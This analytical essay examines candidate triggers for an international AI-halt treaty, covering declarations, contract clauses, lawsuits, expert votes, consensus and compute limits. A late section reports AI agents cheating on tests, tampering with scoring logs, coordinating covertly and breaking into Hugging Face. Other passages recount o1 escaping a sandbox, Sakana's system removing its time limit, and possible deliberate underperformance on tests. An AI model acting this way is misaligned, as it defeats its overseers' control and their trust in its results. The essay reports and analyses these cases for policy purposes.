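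The "Sparks" study would not have counted as a declaration, because its authors worked for Microsoft and OpenAI had developed GPT-4. If OpenAI's board had gone further than the study and called GPT-4 a complete AGI, Microsoft would have lost its rights to the model. This is slight evidence against the charge that the paper was mere publicity, although calling GPT-4 an "incomplete" AGI did not threaten Microsoft's licence.

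Cowen was an outside user of o3, so his post would not have counted either. Altman's remark in December 2025 that "we built AGIs" came closest to a declaration before the cut-off. But he said it in an interview and named no system, and OpenAI's own rule left the decision to its board. A treaty that relied on declarations would have to require them in writing and specify who may sign them.

### The promise in OpenAI's Charter

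The Microsoft contract never required anyone to stop developing AI, but the Charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and gives a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years as an example of a typical condition.

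A condition like this would apply earlier than one that waits for AGI to exist. However, it depends on a forecast that no test of an existing model could confirm.

A rival had arguably met the condition by the end of 2025. If Altman was right that OpenAI had already built AGIs, a competitor with similar models must have had a good chance of doing so within two years. Anthropic would be the obvious candidate, since METR measured a longer time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 than for GPT-5. But the promise covers only a project that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does, so OpenAI could cite its executives' claims to have built AGI as proof that it got there first and was not bound. OpenAI could also decide that the rival was not value-aligned, because the Charter names no one else to judge.

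### How the Microsoft clause changed and disappeared

In October 2025 OpenAI lost its sole power to decide. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would now verify any declaration of AGI. Some of the consequences still depended on the panel:

- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end once the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first.
- The two companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified AGI.

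Microsoft's rights to models and products no longer depended on whether AGI had been declared. They would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI. Microsoft would therefore have lost much less from an early declaration than before.

The panel's role was to verify a declaration, and the announcement gave it no power to start an inquiry itself. In a halt treaty this would be a serious defect, because a developer could prevent any finding by staying silent. A treaty panel would need the power to examine a system whether or not its developer had declared it to be AGI.

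The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies didn't say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Altman and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition. In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but they described neither (OpenAI, 2026).

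The clause appears to have ended two months later. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. Willison reads the phrase about technology progress as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder also reported that the clause was gone. They are very probably right, because nothing in the announced terms depends on AGI any more. However, the announcement does not mention AGI, and the companies published only a summary of the new terms.

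OpenAI had considered removing the clause before. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company discussed it because the clause could make it harder to raise money from Microsoft and others when OpenAI wanted data centres that might cost at least $100 billion each.

The clause therefore lasted nearly seven years and never took effect. States can also amend a treaty, though this is harder when many of them have to agree. Pressure to amend would probably be strongest when AGI seemed close, because the trigger would place little burden on its parties until then.

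### Musk's request to a court

In February 2024 Musk asked a California state court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI. He asked for the same ruling on Q*, a secret OpenAI project he knew of from news reports. He had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars and alleged that its founders had promised him they would develop AGI for the benefit of humanity rather than for profit. If GPT-4 was AGI, it also fell outside Microsoft's licence.

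The first of his two kinds of evidence was exam results. GPT-4 had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and in the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, and had got 77% on an advanced sommelier exam. Bubeck's warning about Amazon's interview questions applies to these results too.

The second was the "Sparks" study. Musk quoted its conclusions several times and stressed that they came from "Microsoft's own scientists". This was clever, because a court might well give extra weight to a statement that runs against the interests of the speaker's employer. But the sentence he relied on most contains the words "early (yet still incomplete)", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely have pointed this out, since an incomplete AGI might not be an AGI.

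A judge would also have had to choose a definition. Musk described AGI as a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human", which is close to Miotti's wording. He claimed that GPT-4 was superior to humans on "a wide variety" of economically valuable tasks, whereas the 2019 contract requires "most" economically valuable work. His claim might have succeeded under Miotti's definition. If the contract's definition governed Microsoft's licence, three exams and a study of made-up tasks would have fallen far short of showing that GPT-4 met it. In its answer to a later lawsuit, OpenAI (2025) described AGI differently, as AI "with the ability to outperform humans", without specifying how many humans or at which tasks.

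Musk's request was also difficult because he accepted that, for the purposes of the licence, OpenAI's board decided whether the company had attained AGI. He wanted the court to decide instead because he considered the new board neither expert nor independent. A cautious judge might have asked only whether the board had acted honestly, which is a more familiar question for a court. A treaty could avoid this problem by having a court decide directly whether AGI had been attained.

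The litigation ended, for the time being, without an answer. Local News Matters reported that the state court classified the case as complex and assigned it to a single judge. By October 2024, OpenAI was asking a court to dismiss a second lawsuit (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk’s chances against OpenAI look grim*). The case that went to trial in 2026 was in federal court, where Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that it was not "a technical case". The Information reported that she also barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, because the issue was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

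In May 2026 the nine jurors took two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to the German broadcaster DW. The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026), so the verdict did not settle whether GPT-4 was AGI. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The verdict came more than three years after GPT-4's release. By then OpenAI had released o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. A treaty could set strict deadlines for its court and let it order a temporary stop while it considered a case, but that stop would itself halt development because of an unproven claim.

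Courts have one advantage over the other three rules in that they can uncover hidden evidence. The public learned the contract's definition of AGI because the contract was a trial exhibit. A court with similar powers could perhaps have made Microsoft and OpenAI hand over the early version of GPT-4, which would have answered one of the main objections to the "Sparks" study.

Cowen's claim about o3 would probably have done badly in court, because he gave no definition of AGI and judged the answers himself. A lawyer for OpenAI would have asked him about both. A government that wanted a ruling on o3 would have needed new tests and expert witnesses.

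The people most willing to sue may also gain from a halt. Musk already owned a rival AI company, xAI, when he filed his complaint. Under a treaty, a government whose companies had fallen behind would have a similar motive to take the leading country to court. The leading country would certainly raise that motive, although the motive would not make the evidence wrong.

### A vote by experts

A panel could decide faster than a court and would understand the technology better. Its decision would depend heavily on who sat on it, even if nobody tried to influence the selection.

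Suppose that a share p of all eligible experts would call a certain system AGI, and that the treaty body draws fifteen of them by lot. A simple majority is eight, so the chance of a halt is

P = Σ C(15, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(15 − k), for k from 8 to 15,

where C(15, k) is the number of ways to choose k experts from fifteen. For a two-thirds majority, the sum starts at ten.

| Share of all experts who would say yes | Chance of a simple majority | Chance of a two-thirds majority |
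|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5% | Under 1% |
| 40% | 21% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 15% |
| 60% | 79% | 40% |

If 40% of experts thought that a system was AGI, a panel deciding by simple majority would start a halt about one time in five, even though most of the field disagreed. A two-thirds rule would make that mistake rare, but if 60% of experts wanted a halt, the panel would fail to start one 60% of the time. A larger panel would reduce the role of chance under either rule.

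Governments probably wouldn't choose the experts by lottery. A country with leading AI companies would nominate experts who set a high standard for AGI, while one that feared those companies would prefer experts with a low standard. Researchers disagree enough that both could find respected candidates. Many experts also work for developers or own shares in them, and excluding them all would leave out much of the best knowledge of the newest systems.

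Voting creates another problem when a definition has several parts. Imagine a treaty under which an AGI must perform a wide range of tasks, be reliable and work autonomously, and three experts who judge one system:

| | Wide range of tasks | Reliable | Autonomous | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second expert | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third expert | No | Yes | Yes | No |
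| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on each part separately, every part passes by two votes to one, so the system counts as an AGI. If it votes only on the conclusion, it decides unanimously that the system is not an AGI. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. No way of counting the votes can remove it, so a treaty would have to specify what the experts vote on. The problem would be worse under a rule with ten parts, such as one that required a system to beat the human median in all ten of DeepMind's faculties.

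In 2023 a panel would probably have voted against the "Sparks" claim. Even "Sparks" called GPT-4 incomplete, and Marcus, Sap and Gopnik all doubted the claim or the methods behind it. A panel told to apply Miotti's definition literally might have decided differently, because that definition allows large gaps. But experts asked whether something is AGI would find it hard to ignore their own understanding of the term.

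The o3 claim had little more support among specialists. Chollet denied that the o3 preview was AGI, Brown thought people were reading too much into its scores, and Marcus rejected Cowen's claim outright. Mollick was undecided. Cowen is an economist and might not have qualified for the panel. These statements can't replace a poll, since people with strong opinions are more likely to publish them, but they give no sign that a majority of specialists accepted the claim.

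### Waiting for scientific consensus

A treaty's trigger could also depend on general agreement among experts that AGI exists. This would avoid the risk of an unlucky or biased selection of fifteen people, but somebody would still have to determine whether the experts agreed.

The obvious way to establish whether experts generally agree that AGI has arrived is to survey them. The treaty would have to specify which experts to ask, what share of them must say yes and which definition of AGI to put in the question. If it required 90% to say yes, a small minority could prevent a halt. Lowering the threshold to a bare majority would avoid that, but would hardly count as general agreement. Somebody would also have to repeat the survey after every major release.

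There was no consensus that AGI had arrived when either of the earlier claims was made. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report*, the nearest thing to an official scientific view, described AGI as a potential future technology. A single economist's blog post about o3 three months later could not have changed that view. The argument by Chen and colleagues in *Nature* might have had more influence, but philosophers were disputing it within days, and it appeared after the cut-off.

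A rule requiring expert consensus would be particularly slow to trigger a halt, because experts can agree on every test result and still disagree about the definition of AGI. A developer could also prolong the disagreement by funding research that questions each new result. The rule would suit governments that wanted to sign a treaty and keep developing AI, since they could always point to a respected scientist who was not yet convinced.

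### GPT-6 Astra

Better systems have not made the decision much easier. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the company's release of GPT-6 Astra the beginning of "the AGI era" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, then said that AGI had arrived. Both statements came too late for the retroactive test, but they concern a much stronger system than any of the four in it.

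The AGI Society, which has an AGI conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. A treaty body would have had to supply all three before it could check their claims.

Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version of Chollet's test, with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize warned that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. By OpenAI's own figures, Astra did less well on some tests of practical work, scoring 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

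The comparison also had gaps. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass as human in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something that its designers cannot explain. Nobody had directly tested Astra on several other proposed abilities. Evidence about an older model is suggestive, since Astra is presumably at least as good, but a trigger that stops an industry should rest on tests of the system itself.

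A similar problem arose days after the two statements, when OpenAI announced a possible solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations that describe moving fluids. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra had helped to check it. The AGI Society therefore warned against crediting Astra with the other model's work. If the treaty covered unreleased models, the internal model might have been the stronger candidate for AGI.

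The AGI Society concluded that there is still no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. One of the more precise proposals comes from Marcus and Miles Brundage, who listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited the list in his response to Huang. A panel could apply such a rule if the treaty's parties had adopted it in advance, but a private agreement between two people would not bind them.

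Under a treaty that relied on developers' declarations, Brockman's remark would have come much closer to counting than Altman's, because he was talking about a particular model. But he said "for me personally," so it probably still would not have counted as a statement by OpenAI. Huang's statement would not have counted at all, since Nvidia supplies chips and did not develop Astra. Both men could also speak freely because neither a halt nor, by then, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft depended on what they said. With a treaty in force, Brockman could have stopped his company's research, and a halt would have left Huang's biggest customers with much less need for new chips.

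## What an early firing or a failure to fire would show

Whether AI development should have stopped by the end of 2025 depends on the wording of the trigger. In the table, "no" means the wording does not fire, and "open" means the text does not settle the question. "No score" means the wording does not fire because nobody had published the result it requires.

| Wording | Reading | GPT-4 | o3 | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
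|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's definition of AGI | Literal | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Miotti's definition of AGI | Purposive | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| European definition of a general-purpose model, used as a trigger | Literal | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "Emerging" in the Levels framework | Both | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| "Competent" in the Levels framework | Both | No | Open | Open | Open |
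| Average of 50% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test | Both | No | No score | Fires | No score |
| Average of 80% or 100% on that test | Both | No | No score | No | No score |
| Coherence-based measure of 50% | Both | No | No score | No | No score |
| Above the human median in all ten DeepMind faculties | Both | No score | No score | No score | No score |
| All four Metaculus requirements | Both | No | No | No | No |
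| OpenAI's Charter, physical work included | Literal | No | No | No | No |
| OpenAI's Charter, computer work only | Purposive | No | No | No | Open |
| Miotti's definition of superintelligence | Both | No | No | No | No |
| Superintelligence in MIRI's draft or the Statement on Superintelligence | Both | No | No | No | No |
| Miotti's limit of 10^24 FLOP | Purposive | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
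| MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP | Both | No (exempt as an existing model) | Fires | Fires | Fires |

The verdicts on Miotti's two definitions depend on reading "human-level" as the level of the people who normally do a task. If it meant the level of the best experts, his definition of AGI would not fire on any of the four systems. If it meant the level of a typical adult, his definition of superintelligence might fire on all of them. The compute verdicts rely on outside estimates, which put GPT-4 at about twenty times the limit in both drafts. MIRI's draft would still allow GPT-4, because OpenAI had a working version before January 2023 and the draft lets people keep existing models. Its limit would apply to GPT-4 only if OpenAI had later trained it further, using more than 10^23 additional FLOP.

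Three triggers based on ability would therefore have fired on GPT-4 in 2023, and a fourth only on GPT-5, in October 2025. For the "Competent" row, DeepMind's researchers would probably have answered "no" for 2025, since Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that the 2025 update of their paper still rates AI as "Emerging", below "Competent".

### Two charges against an early firing

Suppose Miotti's definition had triggered a halt over GPT-4. A critic could say that GPT-4 was not generally intelligent, so the trigger fired in error, or accept that it was generally intelligent and say that a halt was unnecessary. A smoke alarm can go wrong in the same two ways. Steam from a shower may set it off, which calls for a better sensor, or it may correctly detect smoke from burnt toast, which calls for a milder response than evacuating the building.

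*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) argues that good test results are poor evidence of general intelligence. It responds to Chen and colleagues' argument in *Nature* about the models of 2025, so its objection applies even more strongly to GPT-4. It mentions pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them and could then do the same with new photographs, which doesn't show that pigeons reason abstractly. It also describes an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. They often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models remained confident.

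The news experiment is good evidence that a model can match people's answers without sharing their judgement. It does not show that Miotti's definition misfired, because the definition concerns only performance. If general intelligence requires more than performance, the drafters named the wrong property, but a government that applied the definition as written made no mistake.

The European definition is much easier to criticize for counting systems that aren't generally intelligent. As a halt trigger, it would have banned a model with 600 million parameters, which hardly anyone would call generally intelligent. "Emerging" is the least open to this criticism, because it only requires a system to perform at the level of an unskilled adult.

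AI had caused no catastrophe by the end of 2025. This is strong evidence that GPT-4 itself, which millions of people had used, was not catastrophically dangerous. It is much weaker evidence that a halt was unnecessary, because the halt's main purpose would have been to prevent later systems, some of which did not yet exist in 2025.

A few years without a catastrophe also don't show that the risk was low. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% a year, three years would have passed without one about 73% of the time (0.9^3 ≈ 0.73). At 50% a year, the figure falls to about 13%. The lack of a catastrophe is therefore strong evidence against the view that one would come almost immediately, but only weak evidence against a risk of 10% a year.

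Supporters of an early halt reply that a safety margin should take effect before the danger arrives. According to the announcement of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, there is probably a point after which humans could no longer recover from a failure to control AI. MIRI's researchers do not know where that point is, so they would stop all work that advances general AI. A halt that came in time would always look unnecessary to some people, because the disaster would not have happened.

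This reply is sound, but no period without a disaster, however long, could count against it. It would also have justified a halt at GPT-2. Supporters therefore have to defend the size of the safety margin, and MIRI's researchers can offer only a rough judgement. For example, *Article II* of the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let people own the equivalent of 16 H100s, which are powerful AI chips, without monitoring. According to a footnote, this limit is twice what the book calls clearly safe but is "likely still safe for some time yet", and the treaty's institutions would decide on later changes.

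The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than the critics of an early halt. In AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that even a correct finding of AGI would give policymakers no reason to act. The first nuclear explosion was unmistakable and changed world politics at once, but they expect neither to be true of AGI. They also distinguish a system's capability, how well it solves the tasks it gets, from its power, its ability to change the world around it. People decide how much power to give a system, so in their view a very capable one can remain a tool.

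If they are right, a trigger based on generality is a mistake whenever it fires. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which answers a longer essay by the same pair, accepts that AI progress has no sudden jumps but denies that this makes it safe. It compares this progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still dangerous to ski down. That is a good answer to the claim that a danger needs a sharp boundary. But it only supports stopping AI development at some point, and gives no reason to choose the point when a system reaches human level at a wide variety of tasks.

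The distinction between capability and power is also less reassuring when people misuse AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, treats biosecurity as the most concrete catastrophic risk. A person who wanted to make a biological weapon could supply the physical labor, money and laboratory that a model lacks.

### What a halt at GPT-4 would have prevented and forgone

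If every country had complied, nobody would have built o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or the models of 2026. Nobody can know whether the halt would have prevented a catastrophe, because none had happened by the cut-off and the later risks are still disputed.

An early halt would have been easier to enforce than a late one. MIRI points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC's machines come from a single company, ASML. Inspectors could watch those few companies. MIRI's researchers expect production to become less concentrated and the hardware to spread, so inspectors would have more to find with each year of delay. This is a reason to stop early even if GPT-4 posed no danger.

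The effect of an early halt on peace is less clear. MIRI warns that a state might attack another to stop it from building superintelligence, and presents its agreement as a way to prevent such a war. But its researchers also propose using sanctions and visa bans to pressure countries that stayed out into joining. A government that saw GPT-4 as a harmless chatbot would probably have resented that pressure, so a halt in 2023 could itself have caused conflicts.

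What people would have lost immediately depends on what the treaty banned once triggered. Miotti's draft bans use as well as development, so people would have lost GPT-4 itself. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals who used AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures show that people wanted the product, but they don't measure how much good it did. Some of those lawyers cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. Under MIRI's draft, people could have kept GPT-4 and would have lost only later improvements.

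Economists disagree about what such improvements are worth. As evidence that current AI is not generally intelligent, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity (how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital) by at most 0.66% over ten years. The estimate would also imply that a halt costs fairly little, though they do not draw that conclusion.

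Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity and computers did. If so, companies allowed to keep GPT-4 could have spent years finding uses for it, and would have felt the lack of better models only gradually. But MIRI's researchers think a halt might have to last for decades, and over that time the loss could become very large.

A halt would also have limited what researchers could learn about controlling advanced AI. They could have continued to study GPT-4, but not agents that work for days and coordinate with each other. Deciding whether to have a halt largely means deciding whether what they would learn from such agents is worth the risk of building them.

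### Whether a trigger that has not fired is well set or too late

A trigger that had not fired by the end of 2025 may have been well set, because no system yet justified a halt. It may also have been set to fire too late, or been unable to fire at all. Nobody could use the record up to 2025 to tell these cases apart, because in all three it would contain no firing and no catastrophe.

A trigger based on the definition in OpenAI's Charter might not fire even for a very capable system. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that outperforming humans at most economically valuable work is a property of the world, and that nobody can test for it in a laboratory. In their example, an AI cannot outperform a medical researcher, however clever it is, if society refuses to let it run large experiments on people. Under such a treaty, a ban on AI doctors could therefore help keep AI development legal.

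This delay would not trouble Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to have its main effects only as people adopt it. The AI Futures Project disagrees because it worries most about adoption by the AI companies themselves, along with governments and armed forces. A company could use AI to speed up its own research long before AI did most of the world's work. In that case, a trigger based on the Charter's definition would fire too late or never.

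The two sides partly agree about self-improving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can speed up AI research without limit, but they admit they could be wrong and want early-warning systems for it. They also say that definitions of AGI don't capture this risk, because AGI and such a speed-up could each arrive without the other. A treaty drafter worried about self-improving AI would do better to write a clause about AI research than to rely on a definition of AGI.

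Some people doubt that any trigger could fire at the right moment, because there may not be one. Milan published a letter from Andrew Conner, who compares AI with the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Machines far outperform people at digging, do about as well at washing dishes, and can barely make clothes, so it would be meaningless to ask when they overtook humans at mechanical work. Conner thinks we may not even notice the day when AI is better than nearly all humans at nearly all tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes a 2024 interview in which Altman said something similar, predicting that people would not agree on the month or even the year.

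This objection is weaker against a treaty than against a theory of intelligence. Nobody becomes an adult overnight, yet countries set a voting age, and most people accept that a legal line can be somewhat arbitrary. The harder problem is where to put the line. The AI Futures Project observes that nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but anybody can say that he was cleverer than a tree shrew. Similarly, governments will keep arguing about a system close to human level but would probably agree about one far above it. Drafters must therefore choose between an early trigger that governments dispute and a late one that they accept but that may leave no time to act.

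### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them. The break-in gives some idea of how much time was left. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both safety organisations, learned in six days on OpenAI's premises.

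Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents were working on a test called ExploitGym in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate them. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every task. Over several days they then worked together to make the scoring software accept the cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. They coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary on a company blog, gives METR's count as more than 70,000 messages and 700 agents in the attack itself.

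A trigger that GPT-4 set off in 2023 would have fired about three years before the break-in, and one set at 50% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test would have fired nine months before it. Triggers that had not fired by the end of 2025 had only six months left before the break-in. The Charter's definition was almost certainly not met in that time if it includes physical work, since even on a test of computer-based freelance projects, the best agent in July 2026 completed only about 16% of them.

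A milder version of the same behaviour had appeared almost two years before the break-in. Scott Alexander describes it in *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024). OpenAI had asked o1 to break into a protected file as a test of its hacking ability, but the testers had set up the sandbox wrongly and the file was out of reach. o1 found another badly configured part of the computer, used it to create a new sandbox that contained the file, and read it there. OpenAI considered this benign but saw some elements of power-seeking in it. A body that watched for behaviour rather than generality could have taken this as a warning.

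The break-in also counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people decide how much power an AI has, because nobody gave these agents access to Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had built poor sandboxes, and that better ones are the kind of control they recommend. That may be true, but their position then depends on sandboxes never failing, even as AI systems get better at escaping them.

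Still, the break-in does not prove that a catastrophe was close. According to noze's summary, METR concluded that the agents' goal was to understand how the scoring software worked. They were apparently trying to cheat on a test, not to seize control of anything. It is worrying that such a petty aim led to a serious attack, but the attack does not show what the agents would have done with a larger aim.

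The cause is also uncertain. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full investigation should establish, including whether particular training runs had rewarded such behaviour and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months. The records were also unreliable, since according to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

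Outsiders have to trust the investigators on much of this. METR writes that OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions, except in cases METR marks. One reader on LessWrong, a forum that also carried the report, objected to OpenAI's very restrictive terms of access and wanted the kind of independence that American transport accident investigators have. The same discussion includes a quote from an agent that refused to take part and called another agent's actions malicious, so the attack doesn't show how every agent would behave.

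The break-in gives the least support to a trigger based on generality. The agents needed to be able to hack and coordinate, but they could have been hopeless at music, drawing or most other things. An early generality trigger would have prevented the break-in only by stopping all advanced AI, not by detecting the abilities that caused the harm.

### Moving the goalposts

People often accuse AI sceptics of raising the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it. Alexander gives a history of such cases. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a machine could think if it could pass as human in conversation. In the 1970s some scientists suggested chess as the test, and in the 2010s some chose the Winograd schema, a test about pronouns that also appears in the Metaculus question. Machines then won at chess and solved the pronoun problems, but hardly anyone concluded that they were intelligent.

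Alexander considers three explanations and accepts all of them. Intelligence may be easier to imitate than people expected, or people may be too proud to credit a machine with it. The third, which he thinks is the most likely, is that intelligence is always made of unintelligent parts, so it stops looking like intelligence once someone understands how it works.

Alexander worries that people will treat signs of danger the same way. In 2024 an AI system from the Japanese company Sakana removed a time limit that its developers had set. Years earlier this would have sounded like the start of a catastrophe, but it had a mundane explanation. The system's coding tool passes error messages to a language model to fix, so when the system ran out of time, the model removed the limit. Alexander concludes that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". That seems too strong, since METR and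 others took the Hugging Face break-in seriously.

Sceptics, conversely, accuse companies and enthusiasts of lowering the bar. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus calls this "mission creep" and contrasts OpenAI's phrase from February 2023, "generally smarter than humans", with definitions based on economic value. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say the claim in *Nature* also depends on a weakened meaning of AGI.

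Changing a standard can be legitimate when a system passes the test but clearly lacks the ability the test was meant to measure. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, won by searching through enormous numbers of moves and could do nothing else. Chess had proved a poor proxy for intelligence, and a treaty that stopped AI research over Deep Blue would have been absurd. Raising the bar just to avoid a result is not legitimate, because the only objection is to the result itself.

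If somebody stated the new standard before any system met the old one, they can't have invented it to escape the result.

| Change of standard | When a system met the old one | When somebody stated the new one | Stated beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From chess to conversation | 1997 | 1950 | Yes |
| From competent answers to Marcus's "resourcefulness and reliability" | 2023, according to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | 2022 | Yes |
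| From the first ARC-AGI puzzles to ARC-AGI-2 | December 2024, if the bar is 85% | March 2025 | No |
| From AGI to Altman's version of superintelligence | By December 2025, according to Altman | December 2025 | No |

ARC-AGI-2 fails the check, but that doesn't make it an evasion, because Chollet had never accepted a high score on the first puzzles as proof of AGI. It also helps to ask whether ordinary people meet the new standard. ARC-AGI-2 passes on this point, since members of the public solved most of the puzzles they tried. Altman's proposal does worse, because he would require a system to do certain jobs better than any person could.

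The check also applies to people who lower their standard for AGI. Cowen stated no standard before he called o3 AGI, so nobody could hold him to one. A treaty, however, can announce such changes in advance. Miotti's draft states from the start that its compute limits will have to fall as algorithms improve, so a government could not call a later reduction a trick.

Test questions need an exception. When a language model solved the Winograd problems, some researchers suspected that its training data had included the known examples. If questions leak, a treaty body has to replace them after the fact. This keeps the threshold the same, provided that people find the new questions no harder than the old ones.

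The check is easy to abuse, because by 2023 researchers had published so many definitions that anyone could find an old one to suit them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to a 2007 definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which concerns an agent's ability to achieve goals in a broad range of environments. This definition predates every system in dispute, but it sets no threshold, so its age does not settle whether GPT-5 meets it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object that others redefine AGI in economic terms, yet they use productivity and company returns as evidence themselves. A treaty could avoid this problem by adopting one standard and applying any change only to systems released afterward.

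### Limits of the retroactive test

The verdicts in the table are less independent of the systems than they look. Miotti wrote his draft after GPT-4's release, and Hendrycks and colleagues designed their test when they could see what GPT-4 and GPT-5 did badly. A threshold of 50% separates those two models, but so does any other number from 28% to 57%, and anyone who chooses a threshold now already knows the scores. Investors who design a trading rule to fit past prices face the same problem, because the rule may fail on next year's prices.

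Only the Charter and the Metaculus question certainly predate 2023. Neither clearly fires on any of the four systems. That might mean people set higher standards before they saw GPT-4, but two wordings are too few to establish a pattern.

A real treaty would also have changed the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companies have enormous incentives to declare a system AGI, because doing so could support their valuations and attract customers and talent. Under a halt trigger, the same declaration would shut down their research. Microsoft would probably not have published a paper about "sparks" of AGI, and developers might have trained their models to do badly on the treaty's tests or left out a feature to stay below the threshold. The published scores come from companies that wanted high ones, so the retroactive test probably makes triggers look more likely to fire than they would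 have been.

On the other hand, governments that feared a rival's AI would have paid for tests that nobody ran in reality, so o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 might have had scores on every measure. It is hard to say which effect would have been larger. Both would have mattered less for compute limits, although developers could have tried to hide their chips.

It is also easy to read too much into a single firing. Consider an invented example. Before testing a wording, a drafter thinks it equally likely to be well set, meaning that it fires only on systems that justify a halt, or too sensitive, meaning that it fires on almost any good chatbot. The drafter gives a well-set trigger a 20% chance of firing on GPT-4 and an over-sensitive one a 90% chance. The wording fires. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is well set is now

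(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 18%.

This evidence against the wording looks strong mostly because of the assumed 20% chance that a well-set trigger would fire on GPT-4. A drafter who believes in a wide safety margin might put that chance at 60%, and the answer would then be 40%. The two drafters disagree about whether GPT-4 justified a halt, and the firing cannot settle that.

The later firings on o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 add almost no evidence, because a wording with no upper limit that fires on GPT-4 will also fire on better models, whether or not it is well set. The first drafter's probability should therefore stay at 18%. Treating the later firings as three more independent results with the same odds would wrongly lower it to 0.2%.

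The drafter would learn more by testing the wording on a weak model. Suppose a well-set trigger has a 1% chance of firing on a model with 600 million parameters, and an over-sensitive one has an 80% chance. If the trigger does not fire, the probability that it is well set rises from 18% to 52%. If it fires, as the European definition would, the probability falls below 1%.
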